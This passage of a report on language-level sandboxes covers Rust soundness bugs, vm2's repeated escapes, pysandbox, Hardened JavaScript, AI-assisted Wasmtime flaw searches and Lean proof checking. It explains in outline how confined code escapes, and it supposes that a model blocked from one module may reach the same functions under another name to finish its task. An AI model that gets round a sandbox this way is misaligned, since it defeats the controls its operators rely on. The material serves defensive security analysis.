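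Many of the 103 reports may be harmless. In Sim and colleagues' sample, 11 of 30 reports could lead to memory errors, and four of those 11 were still unfixed in version 1.93.0. At the same rate, about 38 of the 103 could lead to memory errors. This estimate is crude and may well be too low, because the sample also included reports of mere inconsistency that developers might never label as unsound. A single such memory error is enough to escape a sandbox, and cve-rs already provides one.

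The totals also depend heavily on who counts the bugs. *An Empirical Study of Rust-Specific Bugs in the rustc Compiler* (2025) classified 22 of 301 compiler bugs as soundness bugs. Sim and colleagues later compared that list with their own, found only four reports on both, and added seven of the others. The earlier study also looked at existing tools for testing the Rust compiler, which had found crashes but no soundness bugs. Such tools can easily detect a crash, but they can't determine whether the compiler should have accepted a program.

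### Unsafe code and calls to C

Even with a perfect type checker, programmers could leave safe Rust in two permitted ways, through `unsafe` blocks and through the foreign function interface. They use `unsafe` blocks for necessary code that handles raw memory addresses the checker can't follow, such as code that talks to the operating system. RustWiki's *Behavior considered undefined*, a page from a copy of the language reference, defines unsafe code as sound if no safe code that calls it can cause undefined behavior. The foreign function interface connects Rust to other languages, most often C, which has no lifetimes to check.

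A host can easily forbid the `unsafe` keyword in a stranger's program, but not in the libraries the program calls, because they need it. Davidoff (2026), in *The unreasonable effectiveness of LLMs for auditing Rust code*, estimates from a rough scan he made in 2020 that 95 percent of the code in Rust's public package registry was safe. The rest belongs to the trusted base, as does the standard library, which has roughly 34,000 functions and a new release every six weeks, according to the Rust Foundation's *How the Rust Standard Library Verification Contest Scaled Past Manual Proof Engineering* (2026). The foundation and Amazon's cloud division have run a contest since November 2024 to prove the library free of undefined behavior.

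AI can also add to the problem when it writes the host's own code, which the sandbox trusts. In 2026 AI produced a Rust version of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, in about a million lines of code. Random Chaos' *Bun Rust rewrite* summarizes a bug report filed while the work was still in progress. An unsafe block had kept the compiler from tracking the link between a reference and the memory it pointed to, so the compiler would accept safe code that freed the memory and then kept reading it.

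### The Rust Project's position on hostile code

According to the Rust Project's *Security policy*, the compiler and its surrounding tools assume that the user's code and all its dependencies are "fully trusted", and the project does not treat attacks that rely on compiling malicious code as vulnerabilities. It judges soundness flaws case by case. A 2019 soundness flaw in the standard library received a CVE entry. CVELogic describes the flaw as letting safe code convert any type to any other, and the project addressed it in version 1.34.2.

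Building a Rust program can run a stranger's code. A package may contain a build script, which the build tool runs before it compiles the package, and procedural macros, which run during compilation to generate more code. Both can do harm without exploiting a soundness flaw. The forum post *Build Security* (2026) warns that merely viewing a project can be dangerous, because some code editors run these parts automatically. A service that accepts Rust source from strangers therefore has to refuse build scripts and procedural macros or run them in a separate sandbox.

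Some Rust users would like to use the language as a sandbox. In the thread *Bug still unresolved since 2015 (cve-rs)*, one user imagines being able to take source code from an enemy's spy agency, forbid `unsafe` and run it safely, though he admits that Rust doesn't yet make this possible. A participant in the formal-soundness thread thinks it never will. He argues that a language sandbox needs a bug-free verifier and compiler, which require a simple language that almost never changes, and that Rust's developers won't accept those constraints. Another forum contributor, quoted in *TWiR quote of the week*, adds that fixing the compiler would not be enough, because a soundness bug in any third-party library also allows malicious code to do anything.

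The Rust Project's goal lies between these views. It wants to fix every known soundness flaw in the type system, "however obscure", and warns that one is likely to become the basis of a real attack if they stay open. It also says these flaws have rarely if ever affected real programs. Davidoff estimates that Rust has about a thousandth as many memory-safety vulnerabilities as C++. These are excellent results against accidental bugs, but the security policy is a better guide when the code's author is trying to escape the sandbox. In systems like safeL4, a kernel that isolates components by requiring them to be written in safe Rust, the policy therefore matters more than the goal of fixing every flaw.

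### Flaws that AI found in 2026

Davidoff leads a volunteer group that works on the security of Rust code. In June 2026 he reported that GPT-5.5, a model from OpenAI, had helped him find dozens of flaws in widely used packages. He looked for memory errors because they are easy to confirm. The model wrote a small test for each suspected flaw, and Miri, a tool that runs Rust code and checks each step against the language's rules, showed whether the flaw was real. He reported a flaw to maintainers only if Miri confirmed it.

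The worst flaw let an image decoder write outside the memory it had reserved. Davidoff had missed it earlier when he tested the decoder with large numbers of automatically generated inputs. He found nothing he would call devastating, using a very basic setup with one model and one prompt.

A security mailing list message (Openwall, 2026) describes another AI-assisted audit of Rust projects. The confirmed findings include soundness issues, as well as ordinary programming mistakes that could crash a program. According to the message, people can now find more of these flaws at lower cost, though the kinds of flaw are not new.

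People have also looked for bugs in the last stage of Rust's compiler, which uses a large shared program called LLVM to produce machine code. A mistake there can undo the type checker's guarantees. In SemiAnalysis' *finding miscompiles for fun not profit*, an engineer with ten years' experience of machine-learning compilers describes spending more than $10,000 in one afternoon running AI agents over compiler code. The agents found hundreds of plausible bugs in LLVM. Many were miscompilations, in which the machine code does something different from the source, and he considered at least one of them quite serious. This is weaker than the evidence Davidoff got from Miri, and an LLVM bug matters to a Rust sandbox only if safe Rust code can trigger it.

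These searches found flaws in libraries and in code generation, not in the rules for types and lifetimes. That is only weak evidence that the type checker is harder for a model to bypass, because Davidoff chose targets that a tool could confirm and audited packages rather than the compiler. A model also would not need to discover a new flaw to bypass the type checker. The 2015 flaw and a working demonstration of it have been public for years, and both are very probably in the training data of a model trained on public code.

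## vm2 and the confinement of JavaScript inside one process

Unlike Rust, JavaScript has no type checker to rely on, and a running program can inspect and change most of the objects it can reach. People have still tried to confine JavaScript inside one process, because doing so is fast and makes it easy to share objects. The best-known attempt is vm2, a package for Node.js, which runs JavaScript outside browsers. When its maintainers gave it up in July 2023, more than 200,000 projects on GitHub depended on it, according to *The indomitable maintainer spirit versus the indifferent cruelty of JavaScript* (Vonblankenburg, 2023).

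### How vm2 wraps objects

Suppose the note-keeping service runs its users' programs in vm2. vm2 first uses a module built into Node.js to give each program its own set of JavaScript's standard objects, such as Array and Error. Programs can easily escape that module, so vm2 adds a second layer. When the service passes in its `notes` object, vm2 gives the program a proxy, an object that stands in for the real one and runs a handler function whenever code reads, changes or calls it. The handler controls which operations reach the real object.

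If the program calls a method on `notes`, the result comes from the host, so it needs a proxy too, as does any error the host raises. Objects that the program passes to the host also need wrapping, because they may contain code that runs when the host accesses them.

A single unwrapped host object can be enough for an escape because of how JavaScript links objects. Almost every object links to a prototype, a shared object that supplies its methods, and the prototype links to the function that constructs objects of that kind. Functions are also objects, so the links continue to a function that turns text into new code. A program that follows the links from one of its own objects reaches the sandbox's version of that function, which gives it no new powers, but from an unwrapped host object it reaches the host's version and can use it to create code that opens the password file.

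JavaScript programs follow prototype links whenever they call an inherited method, so vm2 has to leave those links in place and control where each one leads. Java's reflection, by contrast, was a separate library that a host could at least try to restrict.

The maintainers of vm2 list prototypes, error objects, asynchronous code and special property names called symbols among the ways to get from one object to another. New versions of JavaScript and Node.js keep adding more, so a wrapper that was complete when written can become incomplete without anyone changing it. In 2022, for instance, JavaScript gained a standard way for an error to carry another object as its cause. A 2026 entry in GitLab's *Advisories for Npm/Vm2 package*, a list of published flaws, reports that vm2 cleaned up errors nested in other ways but had missed this one. At least five other entries from 2026 describe flaws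 that depend on recent versions of Node.js.

### The escapes of 2022 and 2023

Patrik Simek started vm2 in about 2014. An older version of its documentation, preserved in a copy of the project, included the claim that it was "immune to all known methods of attacks". Vonblankenburg found no GitHub advisories for its first eight years, but people had reported breakouts as ordinary issues. A user who signed as Cris listed eight and asked the maintainers to publish advisories for past breakouts.

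The project's own GitHub advisories begin in 2022. Ecosyste.ms, a database of software packages, lists a 2022 sandbox escape at 10 out of 10 on the standard severity scale. By July 2023 the project had eight advisories within a year, seven of them within four months. Two of the flaws prompted a government alert, CSA Singapore's *Critical Vulnerabilities in vm2 Library* (2023). Snyk, a company that tracks flaws in packages, lists five vm2 releases between 6 April and 16 May.

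A week after the last of them, SeungHyun Lee of the KAIST Hacking Lab in South Korea reported another escape. The maintainers worked with him but found no satisfactory fix. In the vm2 thread *Discontinued*, XmiliaH, who had maintained the package for four years, wrote that he couldn't fix Lee's findings without changing the whole sandboxing strategy. Node.js was intercepting some calls from the sandbox that he had expected the engine's own code to handle, so objects reached Node.js without a proxy around them.

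On 12 July 2023 the project published advisories for two escapes and shut down. Simek blamed the "growing complexity of Node" and wrote that the problem went beyond a single flaw. He recommended isolated-vm, which gives each program a separate memory area inside V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Node.js. Lee agreed to hold back his demonstration for 28 days, although he thought someone could build a working attack from the written description alone. Capable code-writing models make this risk more worrying because they can also read an advisory and write JavaScript.

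Users in the thread looked for ways to keep using vm2. One proposed rejecting programs containing suspicious words, and another replied that a program can refer to the same functions in many other ways. A third removed nearly all the standard objects from the sandbox and reported that none of the published escapes still worked. That probably helped, but the escapes had been written before the change, as had the attacks researchers used to test two extra rules for the Java sandbox.

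### Revival and the flaws of 2026

Simek released version 3.10.0 on 24 October 2025 under the heading "Resurrection". *JavaScript Sandbox vm2*, a report from the German technology news site heise, found no explanation for his change of mind. While 3.10.0 was the newest version, Snyk's *vm2* page listed no known security issues and gave the package a health score of 94 out of 100. Snyk later listed 13 critical flaws for the same version.

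The first of these flaws to attract attention became public on 26 January 2026. JavaScript uses objects called promises to represent results that will arrive later, and a sandboxed program could receive two kinds. OSV's *CVE-2026-22709* (2026), an entry in a public database of flaws, explains that vm2 filtered what one kind passed to the program but not what the other passed. The flaw scored 9.8 out of 10 for severity, and a short patch in version 3.10.2 fixed it.

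Many more followed in May. CSO Online's *13 new critical holes in JavaScript sandbox allow execution of arbitrary code* (2026) counted 13 critical flaws in Simek's advisories by 8 May. One of them, described in OSV's *CVE-2026-26956* (2026), affected only programs running on Node.js 25 and involved WebAssembly, which Node.js can run as well as JavaScript.

Another flaw published that month let a sandboxed program alter the host's own prototypes, the shared objects that supply methods to everything else in the host. OSV's *CVE-2026-44005* (2026) gives it the maximum score of 10 and traces it to version 3.9.6, which came out before the end of November 2022. The flaw was therefore already present in the spring of 2023, when several skilled people were looking for escapes.

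The older flaws were hard to repair. NVD's *CVE-2023-37466*, the US government's record of an escape left open when the project shut down, describes a way around the filtering of promises. The revived project had a fix for it, but OSV's *CVE-2026-24120* (2026) shows that a program could still get out. GitLab also lists a 2026 bypass of the fix for a second 2023 escape.

A further release, 3.11.4, closed eight more flaws, four of which scored 10, according to heise's *Node.js*. The developers had not reported any attacks using them. OffSeq's *vm2 before 3.12.2 contains an authorization bypass in the NodeVM external-module resolver* (2026) reported another critical flaw on 27 September.

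GitLab lists 45 vm2 advisories for 2026. Judging by their descriptions, at least ten involve a way around an earlier fix or a gap that an earlier fix left open. The list is incomplete, so the total is probably too low, but it overstates the number of full escapes because some of the flaws only let a program run past its time limit or read information about the host.

More than a dozen of the 45 concern Node.js modules that the host had allowed or had tried to block. Wrapping such a module doesn't always help, because a program that can't change the module may still be able to call functions in it that act with the full powers of the host process. These functions are confused deputies, like the library methods that let programs escape the Java sandbox.

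In a few cases, the host had blocked a module under one name, but Node.js offered the same or similar functions under another. A model that gets an error with the first name may try the second simply to finish its task, so this kind of escape doesn't require an attacker.

### How people found the flaws

The best information about the finders comes from 2023. vm2's *Releases* page includes thanks to Lee for one fix and to Takeshi Kaneko of the Japanese company GMO Cybersecurity for two others. XmiliaH found one flaw himself by reading fixes made in other copies of vm2. When a user asked why so many flaws had appeared after years of work, XmiliaH guessed that nobody on the project had looked into these cases before. The low number of earlier reports therefore reflects how little people had searched more than how secure vm2 was.

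Neither GitLab's summaries nor OSV's records for 2026 credit an AI system. AI-assisted search may well have contributed to the jump from eight advisories in a year to 45, but the project's revival is enough to explain it. The revival brought back maintainers who would fix flaws and publish advisories, and every new fix gave searchers something to test. One finder noticed that the code broke a rule in the project's own list of defenses, a comparison that either a person or a model could make.

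### AI agents that ran code in vm2

In May 2026 Kodem, which sells security products, warned in *vm2 Sandbox Escape Vulnerabilities* (2026) that the flaws could affect AI agent frameworks that use vm2 to run JavaScript written by language models, as well as plug-in systems and automation services. These are categories of software rather than confirmed victims.

There is a little evidence about one company, n8n, which makes software for automating office work. Its name is on a modified copy of vm2 whose package page carries Simek's notice from 2023. That suggests n8n relied on vm2 at some point, but not that it used vm2 to run code written by models.

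The maintainers no longer recommend vm2 for code from completely untrusted sources. They expect people to find new escapes and suggest separate processes, containers or virtual machines for stronger isolation. They consider vm2 suitable for plug-ins whose authors the host has vetted, when used with other protections. It is doubtful that a language model counts as a vetted author, particularly if it reads web pages or messages from strangers before it writes the code.

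### Why Victor Stinner abandoned pysandbox

Python programmers had gone through something similar a decade earlier. In 2010 a developer called Tav wrote a sandbox that hid sensitive attributes of Python objects and challenged the language's core developers to break it, which they soon did. Victor Stinner thought the idea was still promising, so he added more protections and released the result as pysandbox in June 2010. He hoped eventually to add it to CPython, the standard implementation of Python.

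In *The pysandbox project is broken*, Stinner (2013) reported that the first escape came after three months, when someone found a way to change the table where Python keeps its built-in functions. Stinner blocked the operations involved, but another method immediately turned out to do the same thing. More flaws came seven months later. In autumn 2013 a security challenge produced two in less than a day. One let an attacker read lines from any file on the disk through an error message, and the other gave access to the trusted code's variables through the record of an error.

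The first of these convinced him that the design could not work. He had blocked the functions that open files, but an unrelated function could still open one to report an error. Because all of CPython was part of the trusted base, nobody could rule out further cases without auditing all of it, and two of its directories alone contained more than 126,000 lines of C.

Stinner also found pysandbox too restrictive to use. To protect the table of built-in functions, he had barred programs from deleting entries from any dictionary, one of Python's most common data structures. The host could not pass its own objects into the sandbox either. vm2 instead tried hard to keep ordinary JavaScript working and to let objects cross between host and sandbox, which is a large part of why it needed so many wrappers.

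Other developers had told Stinner that the design was unsafe, but he wrote that he had to experience it himself. pysandbox now carries a warning to "run python in a sandbox, not the opposite", which in practice means putting the whole Python process inside restrictions that the operating system enforces.

### Hardened JavaScript

Hardened JavaScript keeps untrusted code in the same process but removes the dangerous powers before that code starts. It relies on the ability of JavaScript programs to alter their own environment, which causes vm2 so much trouble. The Conffab talk *Hardened JavaScript* explains that the first program to run can use this ability to make the environment safe for those that follow.

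The host first runs an operation called lockdown, which freezes the standard objects so that no code can change them afterwards. It then creates a compartment for each untrusted program. According to the Hardened JavaScript documentation, lockdown leaves the host's own powerful objects in place, and the compartment determines which of them a program receives. In the note-keeping service, `notes` would be a capability, the only object in a user's compartment that can open a file.

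Programs in different compartments share the frozen standard objects, according to the documentation reproduced by Socket. If a program follows `notes` to its prototype, it reaches an object it already has and cannot change. The host therefore does not need a proxy for every object that crosses between compartments, but it must freeze the objects it hands over.

The main drawback is incompatibility with code that changes the standard objects. Endo, a platform built on Hardened JavaScript, runs most Node.js libraries without modification because they rarely change those objects. The exceptions are shims, which add newer features to older versions of JavaScript and need special permission. At least one vm2 user moved to Endo after the shutdown in 2023 and reported that it met his needs.

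SES, the package that implements Hardened JavaScript, grew out of Google's Caja project and has had flaws of its own. Tenable's *CVE-2025-32792* (2025) describes one from April 2025 that affected web pages using SES to run other people's code. If a page's scripts declared variables in certain newer ways, the confined code could see them. Variables declared the older way were not exposed, so this flaw, too, involved a newer language feature that the sandbox did not handle correctly. The flaw scored 6.8 on an older version of the severity scale, and SES 1.12.0 fixed it.

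This is a much better public record than vm2's. Part of the reason may be that more people attacked vm2, which was a popular target with a reputation for breaking. But the design probably helps too, because freezing a shared object once is simpler than intercepting every way of using it. A compartment still has no separate memory or processor time, so a program inside it can loop forever, and a flaw in the JavaScript engine could give that program access to everything in the process.

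## Wasmtime and the compilation of WebAssembly

WebAssembly's designers meant it for untrusted code from the start, so it never had most of the dangerous powers that vm2 and Hardened JavaScript have to remove from JavaScript. That makes it one of the most favorable cases for confining code by language rules. In spring 2026, the developers of Wasmtime, a program that runs WebAssembly outside browsers, spent three weeks searching their code with AI tools and found two ways out of the sandbox.

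### What WebAssembly leaves out

A WebAssembly program, or module, cannot look up functions by name while it runs, as a Java program can through reflection. Its values have no prototype links like those in JavaScript. It can call only its own functions and those the host supplies as imports.

Researchers have also proved the type system sound with a proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof. *CT-Wasm* (2018), an extension of WebAssembly for cryptographic code, builds on that proof. What a module does next depends on the contents of its memory as well as its remaining instructions, so the proof gives a type to the two together. Write $s$ for the runtime state and $e$ for the remaining instructions. Preservation then becomes

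$$\text{if } \vdash (s, e) : \tau \text{ and } (s, e) \to (s', e'), \text{ then } \vdash (s', e') : \tau$$

Progress for WebAssembly means that a well-typed module has finished, can take another step, or has stopped in a trap, the language's term for a controlled halt after an error such as an access outside the module's memory. Progress in Weirich's tiny language has only the first two cases.

Researchers who worked on Java had to use small models that left out null. WebAssembly is small enough to avoid this problem. *CT-Wasm* added types for secret data and found that most of the changes to the soundness proof were fairly mechanical. *A Program Logic for First-Order Encapsulated WebAssembly* (Watt, Maksimović and colleagues, 2018) later proved a small library correct, though only for a restricted form of the language.

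The review *WebAssembly and Security* (2024) lists an interpreter that has been proven correct and serves as a reference in testing. Engineers can run a random program in both this interpreter and a faster one, and a difference in the results points to an error in the faster one. The group that tested Java's verifiers in 1997 had no such reference and could only compare programs that might each contain errors.

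### How a memory access becomes machine code

The soundness proof covers the WebAssembly language, but Wasmtime compiles modules to machine code before running them. The compiler has to preserve the proof's guarantees, and those about memory are the hardest to preserve.

A module keeps its data in linear memory, a single array of bytes. An address is a position in that array, and the module can compute any address with ordinary arithmetic. The type checker allows this, whereas Java doesn't let programs turn numbers into pointers. The compiled code therefore has to stop every access outside the array.

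Suppose the array starts at address $b$ in the host's memory and is $n$ bytes long. An instruction that accesses $k$ bytes takes a position $i$ from the running program and adds a constant $c$ that is part of the instruction. The machine code should access the address $b + i + c$, and only if

$$i + c + k \le n$$

The compiler can enforce this by putting a comparison before the access or by relying on the processor to detect out-of-bounds accesses. In the original version of the language, $i$ and $c$ are both below $2^{32}$, so $i + c$ is below $2^{33}$ and no access can start more than 8 GiB past the beginning of the array. The host can reserve the addresses beyond the array without putting memory behind them. An access to one of these addresses causes a processor fault, which Wasmtime turns into a trap. Accesses inside the array then run without the delay of a comparison.

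Wasmtime by default reserves 4 GiB for each linear memory and surrounds it with guard pages, which are blocks of addresses with no memory behind them. Debian's record of an earlier flaw, *CVE-2026-24116*, calls guard pages "a key defense-in-depth measure". Wasmtime thus still uses some of the hardware protection that language sandboxes were meant to replace.

Neither method is enough if the compiler computes the wrong address. Scaner-VS's *Rust-wasmtime*, a list of known flaws, describes such a case from 2023. Cranelift, Wasmtime's default compiler, could produce a 35-bit address where the language defines a 33-bit one. A module could then reach up to 32 GiB from the start of its array, four times as far as it should, and access the host's memory. The flaw affected default settings on x86-64 processors, the usual kind in servers. ecosyste.ms' *Security Advisories for wasmtime in cargo* rates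 it critical and lists another serious code-generation flaw from 2021. People were therefore finding compiler errors that broke the sandbox years before language models were used to look for them.

### The search of spring 2026

Wasmtime belongs to the Bytecode Alliance, an association of companies and universities. *Wasmtime's April 9, 2026 Security Advisories* (Bytecode Alliance, 2026) describes how team members from Mozilla, UC San Diego, Akamai and F5 searched Wasmtime for security flaws. Shun Kashiwa of UC San Diego built a system of several AI agents that analyzed the code and then tried to reproduce each suspected flaw. Mozilla contributed techniques from a similar search of its Firefox browser. The team focused on the compilers and on the parts of the runtime that use unsafe Rust.

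The agents found eleven security flaws. They found fewer after the first week and no new ones after the second. They also found many minor bugs that did not affect security.

On 6 April, Crichton (2026) warned users in *Upcoming Security Release for Wasmtime on 2026-04-09* that a critical fix was coming, but did not describe the flaw. The release three days later fixed twelve flaws, of which two were critical, seven moderate and three low in severity. A user had found one of the twelve during ordinary work.

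| Part of Wasmtime | Flaws | Consequences |
|---|---|---|
| Winch, an alternative compiler | 4 | One escape, two host crashes, one leak of host data |
| Cranelift, the default compiler | 2 | One escape, one host crash |
| Component model, which passes data between modules | 4 | Four host crashes |
| Memory allocator | 1 | One leak of data from one module to another |
| Interface for host programs | 1 | One use of memory already freed |

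A crash is less serious than an escape, but it stops everything else in the same process. One user of the note-keeping service could take it offline for all the others.

Four of the seven crashes would have been worse in a host that had reduced its guard pages. Docker's *CVE-2026-34941* describes one of them, an error in converting text between modules. With guard pages, the bad access hits an address with no memory behind it and the process crashes, but without them the module may be able to read the host's data. Another text-conversion flaw could have let a module overwrite host data if the guard pages were missing.

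### How the two escapes worked

JuliaLang's *Wasmtime*, a copy of the Wasmtime project's advisory, describes the critical flaw in Cranelift, which affected only ARM processors. The compiled code calculated the same address twice, once for the bounds check and once for the access, and a faulty rule in the compiler could make the second result differ from the first. A module could then pass the check with a harmless address and read or write anywhere in the host's memory.

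Hosts that kept Wasmtime's default protection against Spectre attacks were safe from this flaw, although the protection was not designed to prevent it. Spectre attacks exploit processors that guess the outcome of a check and continue before the check finishes. A processor that guesses wrong discards its results but leaves traces in its cache, from which an attacker can work out secret data. Wasmtime's protection adds an instruction that makes the address depend on the result of the check, so even a wrong guess cannot lead outside the array. Cranelift's faulty rule applied only when the compiler could merge the address calculation into the access. The extra instruction came between the two, so the compiler never used the rule there.

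Winch had a different error in its address arithmetic. It assumed that the upper half of a 64-bit register was empty when it might still hold old data. According to stack.watch's *Wasmtime Bytecodealliance Wasmtime*, a tracker that reproduces the official descriptions, the first demonstration let a module reach about 4 GiB past its memory, even with guard pages. Variants of the demonstration might have reached any address in the process. The demonstration worked on ARM, but the error was only a theoretical danger on x86-64.

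Winch runs only if the host selects it. A host that kept all the default settings was therefore not exposed to either escape, although both flaws scored 9.0 out of 10 for severity. Gerbet (2026), in *Wasmtime*, recorded that only the crashes applied to Tuleap, a project-management program that uses Wasmtime.

In both cases the module was valid WebAssembly, but the compiled code made an access that the language's rules did not allow. The soundness proof was correct, but it did not cover Cranelift or Winch, so it did not prevent these errors. Writing Wasmtime in Rust did not prevent them either, because Rust's compiler checks Wasmtime's own code and not the machine code that Wasmtime generates from a module.

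### A proof that fell behind the code

The critical error was in one of the rules that the Cranelift compiler uses to turn its internal instructions into processor instructions. Researchers had formally verified these rules and published the results at academic conferences.

Version 32.0.0 of Wasmtime had changed the rules, but nobody had updated the model that the proof relied on. When the team updated it after the AI search, verification flagged the same error. If the proof had been kept current with the code, verification would have caught the flaw when it first appeared, without any language model. This is encouraging for formal verification, but it also means that "formally verified" may apply only to an earlier version of a program than the one people are running.

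The Bytecode Alliance regards the episode as a permanent change. It writes that AI tools are now finding many kinds of flaws faster than ever, especially in large, security-critical programs, and that some of the Wasmtime flaws had existed for a long time. Engineers had spent thousands of hours on each compiler, and the project already tested its code continuously with random inputs, or fuzzing. But the fuzzers had checked only that valid text passed correctly between modules, not whether the host handled invalid text safely. The team thinks that fuzzing with invalid text could have found all three text-conversion flaws.

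The Wasmtime project planned to run the verification automatically on every change to Cranelift's rules and to extend the fuzzers to also check whether invalid programs trap as they should. It also decided to require an AI search of every new feature due to receive the project's highest level of support, and looked for a way to scan the whole code base continuously.

### From four advisories a year to 71

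Wasmtime published twelve advisories on 9 April, three times its total of four for 2025. The last security release of 2025, which Crichton (2025) announced in *Upcoming Security Release for Wasmtime on 2025-11-11*, fixed nothing rated above low. Totals differ between public trackers, and stack.watch lists three flaws for 2025 and 62 for 2026. RustSec is a better basis for comparison because its entries refer to the project's own advisories. Its *Advisories for package 'wasmtime'* has four entries each for 2023 and 2024.

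RustSec lists 71 advisories for Wasmtime and its companion libraries in 2026, up to 30 November. Four came before April, 13 in April and 11 from May through September. Another 34 came in October and nine in November, after five slower months that might have suggested the search had already found most of the flaws.

Part of the October jump came from new code. Ten of the 15 advisories published on 14 October affect only version 46 or later. The newest version on 9 April was 43, so the spring search could not have found those flaws. Most of the 15 let a module crash the host or use up its memory. RustSec's list does not show how the October flaws were found, but the continuous AI scanning the team had planned may have found some of them.

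Five of the year's 71 advisories are critical, and four of those concern the compilers. The two compiler flaws from October are more worrying than April's because both were in Cranelift under its default settings, and both scored 9.9. One affected only ARM processors. The version numbers in its record suggest that it was already present in the releases of 9 April, which would mean the spring search missed it. The other affected every type of processor. It was absent from version 43 but remained in the older, still-supported 36 series until October. The agents' failure to find anything new in their third week was therefore a poor indication of how many flaws remained.

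The fifth critical flaw, also from October, was in the component model. Wasmtime accepted a function without checking the type of its result, and a module could use the mismatch to overwrite part of the host's stack. This flaw comes closest to a failure of type checking, but it was in a layer that developers added to WebAssembly after the 2018 soundness proof.

RustSec rates four more advisories as high, all concerning the library that gives modules access to files. In the worst case, a module with permission to write in one folder could read and write any file the host could access. As in the note-keeping service, the library has to check paths itself because the type system cannot check them.

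### Defenders found them first

One could argue that the system worked. Wasmtime's own developers carried out the April search, and they released fixes on the day they published the flaws. Scaner-VS lists 41 vulnerabilities for Debian's Wasmtime package and records no known exploitation of any of them. The developers also knew the code well and could correct the compiler for everyone at once, which are advantages an attacker lacks. By contrast, vm2's maintainers often had to patch the same kind of flaw again.

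This is a good argument for using Wasmtime rather than vm2, and for letting AI tools search a sandbox before attackers do. It is less reassuring for a host that runs code from a capable model. Wasmtime's source code is public, so an attacker could run the same kind of search, and a few people needed only two weeks to find everything the spring effort produced. The absence of known abuse is also fairly weak evidence that none has occurred. A module could read the host's memory without crashing anything or leaving a record, and few hosts would be looking for it.

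Fixes also take time to reach some users. After the Wasmtime project disclosed a high-severity file-access flaw in August, Debian's *TEMP-0000000-DA2DA0* listed the packages in its stable, testing and development versions as vulnerable, with no fixed package available. Tuleap's developers, by contrast, had installed the April release within a day.

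## Proof checkers searched by AI models in 2026

In 2026, AI models found several flaws in one of the best-known proof checkers, though such software should be among the most likely to apply a language's rules without mistakes. A proof checker only has to accept or reject a mathematical proof written out in complete detail. Its job is simpler than that of Wasmtime, which must compile untrusted programs into fast machine code, and some checkers are short enough for one person to read in full.

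In August 2026, a small team at Anthropic set its model Claude to prove Fermat's Last Theorem in the proof assistant Lean. The finished proof depends on 29,511 other theorems, all of which Anthropic rechecked. It runs to 13 million lines, according to Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026). Nobody will read that many lines, so anyone who believes the proof is mostly trusting the proof checker.

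### Proofs as programs

Lean and Rocq (formerly Coq) treat a mathematical statement as a type, and a proof of the statement as a program of that type. LambdaClass' *The hitchhiker's guide to reading Lean 4 theorems* explains the idea for programmers. A theorem's hypotheses are the parameters of a function, and its conclusion is the return type. "A and B" is the type of pairs containing a proof of A and a proof of B. To prove that "A and B" implies "B and A", it is enough to write a function that swaps the two:

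$$(a, b) \mapsto (b, a) \ :\ A \wedge B \to B \wedge A$$

Checking the proof means checking that the function has this type, much as Java's compiler checks that a method declared to return a string returns one. A proof checker is therefore a type checker. It is sound if it accepts proofs only of statements that follow from the axioms.

False is a type with no values. Because anything follows from a contradiction, the language supplies a function from False to every other type. If a flaw in the checker lets someone write a program $p$ of type False, they can also write a function that takes a value of any type $A$, ignores it, and returns a value of any type $B$ by applying the supplied function to $p$. This is a cast between unrelated types, like the one in the Rust package cve-rs. Conversely, a program that could turn any type into any other could turn a proof of $1 = 1$ into a proof of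 False.

A Java program that confuses types can read the host's memory, whereas the immediate effect of an accepted proof of False is to make every mathematical statement and its negation provable. But Lean is also a programming language, and a Lean program can supply a proof that an array position is in range instead of checking it at run time. With a proof of False, a program could supply such a proof for a position far outside the array, and the program would not check the position at run time.

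### Small kernels and independent checkers

People and AI models rarely write fully detailed proofs by hand. They use tactics, which are programs that work out the small steps and assemble them into a complete proof, called a proof term. The proof kernel then accepts or rejects the term. In *Lean*, lecture notes from an MIT course, Freer and Subramanian (2026) present this small trusted kernel as the reason Lean suits mathematics done with AI. A bad tactic may fail to find a proof, but it can't make a correct kernel accept a false theorem. Schneider and colleagues wanted the same arrangement for compilers.

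Lean's kernel is small compared with Java's library, but it still performs many tasks. *What is the kernel?*, a guide by the developer of an independent checker, lists them. The kernel evaluates expressions, works out their types and decides whether two of them are equal by definition. It also processes definitions of new data types and generates the rules for reasoning about them. Optional extensions speed up work with numbers and text.

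*The kernel and the De Bruijn criterion* compares this with an older design, used by two other proof assistants, Isabelle and HOL Light. In that design, a theorem is a value of a protected type, and other code can obtain one only by calling a few trusted functions. The host in the note-keeping service protected its files with the same technique. A proof assistant of this kind is therefore a language sandbox, and it relies on the soundness of the language it is written in.

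A finished Lean proof is data, so a user can save it and check it with a different program. Chris Bailey wrote one such program, nanoda, in Rust. Mario Carneiro leads the development of another, lean4lean, which is written in Lean so that people can eventually use Lean to prove it correct.

According to *Lean4Lean* (2024), Lean's designers promoted its simpler foundations and external checkers because of regular news of unsoundness in Rocq, which came from the many interacting features in Rocq's kernel. Nobody reported a soundness bug in Lean 3's kernel during its release history, and in 2019 Carneiro proved Lean's logic consistent, assuming that standard set theory with some extra axioms is consistent. But Lean 4 is an almost complete rewrite, so Lean 3's clean record is little evidence that the code people now run is sound.

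In his March 2026 talk *Lean*, Leonardo de Moura (2026), Lean's chief architect, named the small kernel and the independent checking of exported proofs as two of the system's main strengths. Lean's June 2026 slides argue more explicitly that disagreements between independent kernels expose bugs "that neither would catch alone". A false proof would have to get past every checker, and two people working separately in different languages seldom make the same mistake.

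### Keeping hostile tactics away from the kernel

A hostile proof file could attack Lean by tampering with the checker, which is easier than finding a flaw in the kernel. Lean's tactics are full programs that run in the same process as the kernel, and Lean does not confine them. Lean's reference manual warns that tactics can perform arbitrary actions and that building a library from a determined attacker can compromise the user's whole system.

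Lean's developers recommend a tool called comparator for checking proofs that may be dishonest. The user first writes the theorem's statement in a trusted challenge file. Comparator then builds the submitted proof inside a separate sandbox, where its tactics can run arbitrary code, and exports the finished proof term as plain data. Outside the sandbox, it checks the term with Lean's kernel and confirms that the theorem is the one in the challenge file. According to the Lean manual's entry on comparator, the result can be trusted only if the statement in the challenge file is right and no code escapes the sandbox.

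That sandbox comes from landrun, a tool that uses restrictions built into Linux. Lean's developers therefore came to give the same advice as Java's, which is to isolate untrusted code with a barrier outside the language, so that the language's own checker has to check only inert data.

Lean's *Comparator* page describes nanoda as an optional second kernel. Comparator assumes that the user hasn't compiled the untrusted file before, because the file's code could have altered the challenge. A mathematician who has worked on a proof with an AI model for weeks and compiled it hundreds of times doesn't meet that assumption.

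### From writing proofs to finding flaws

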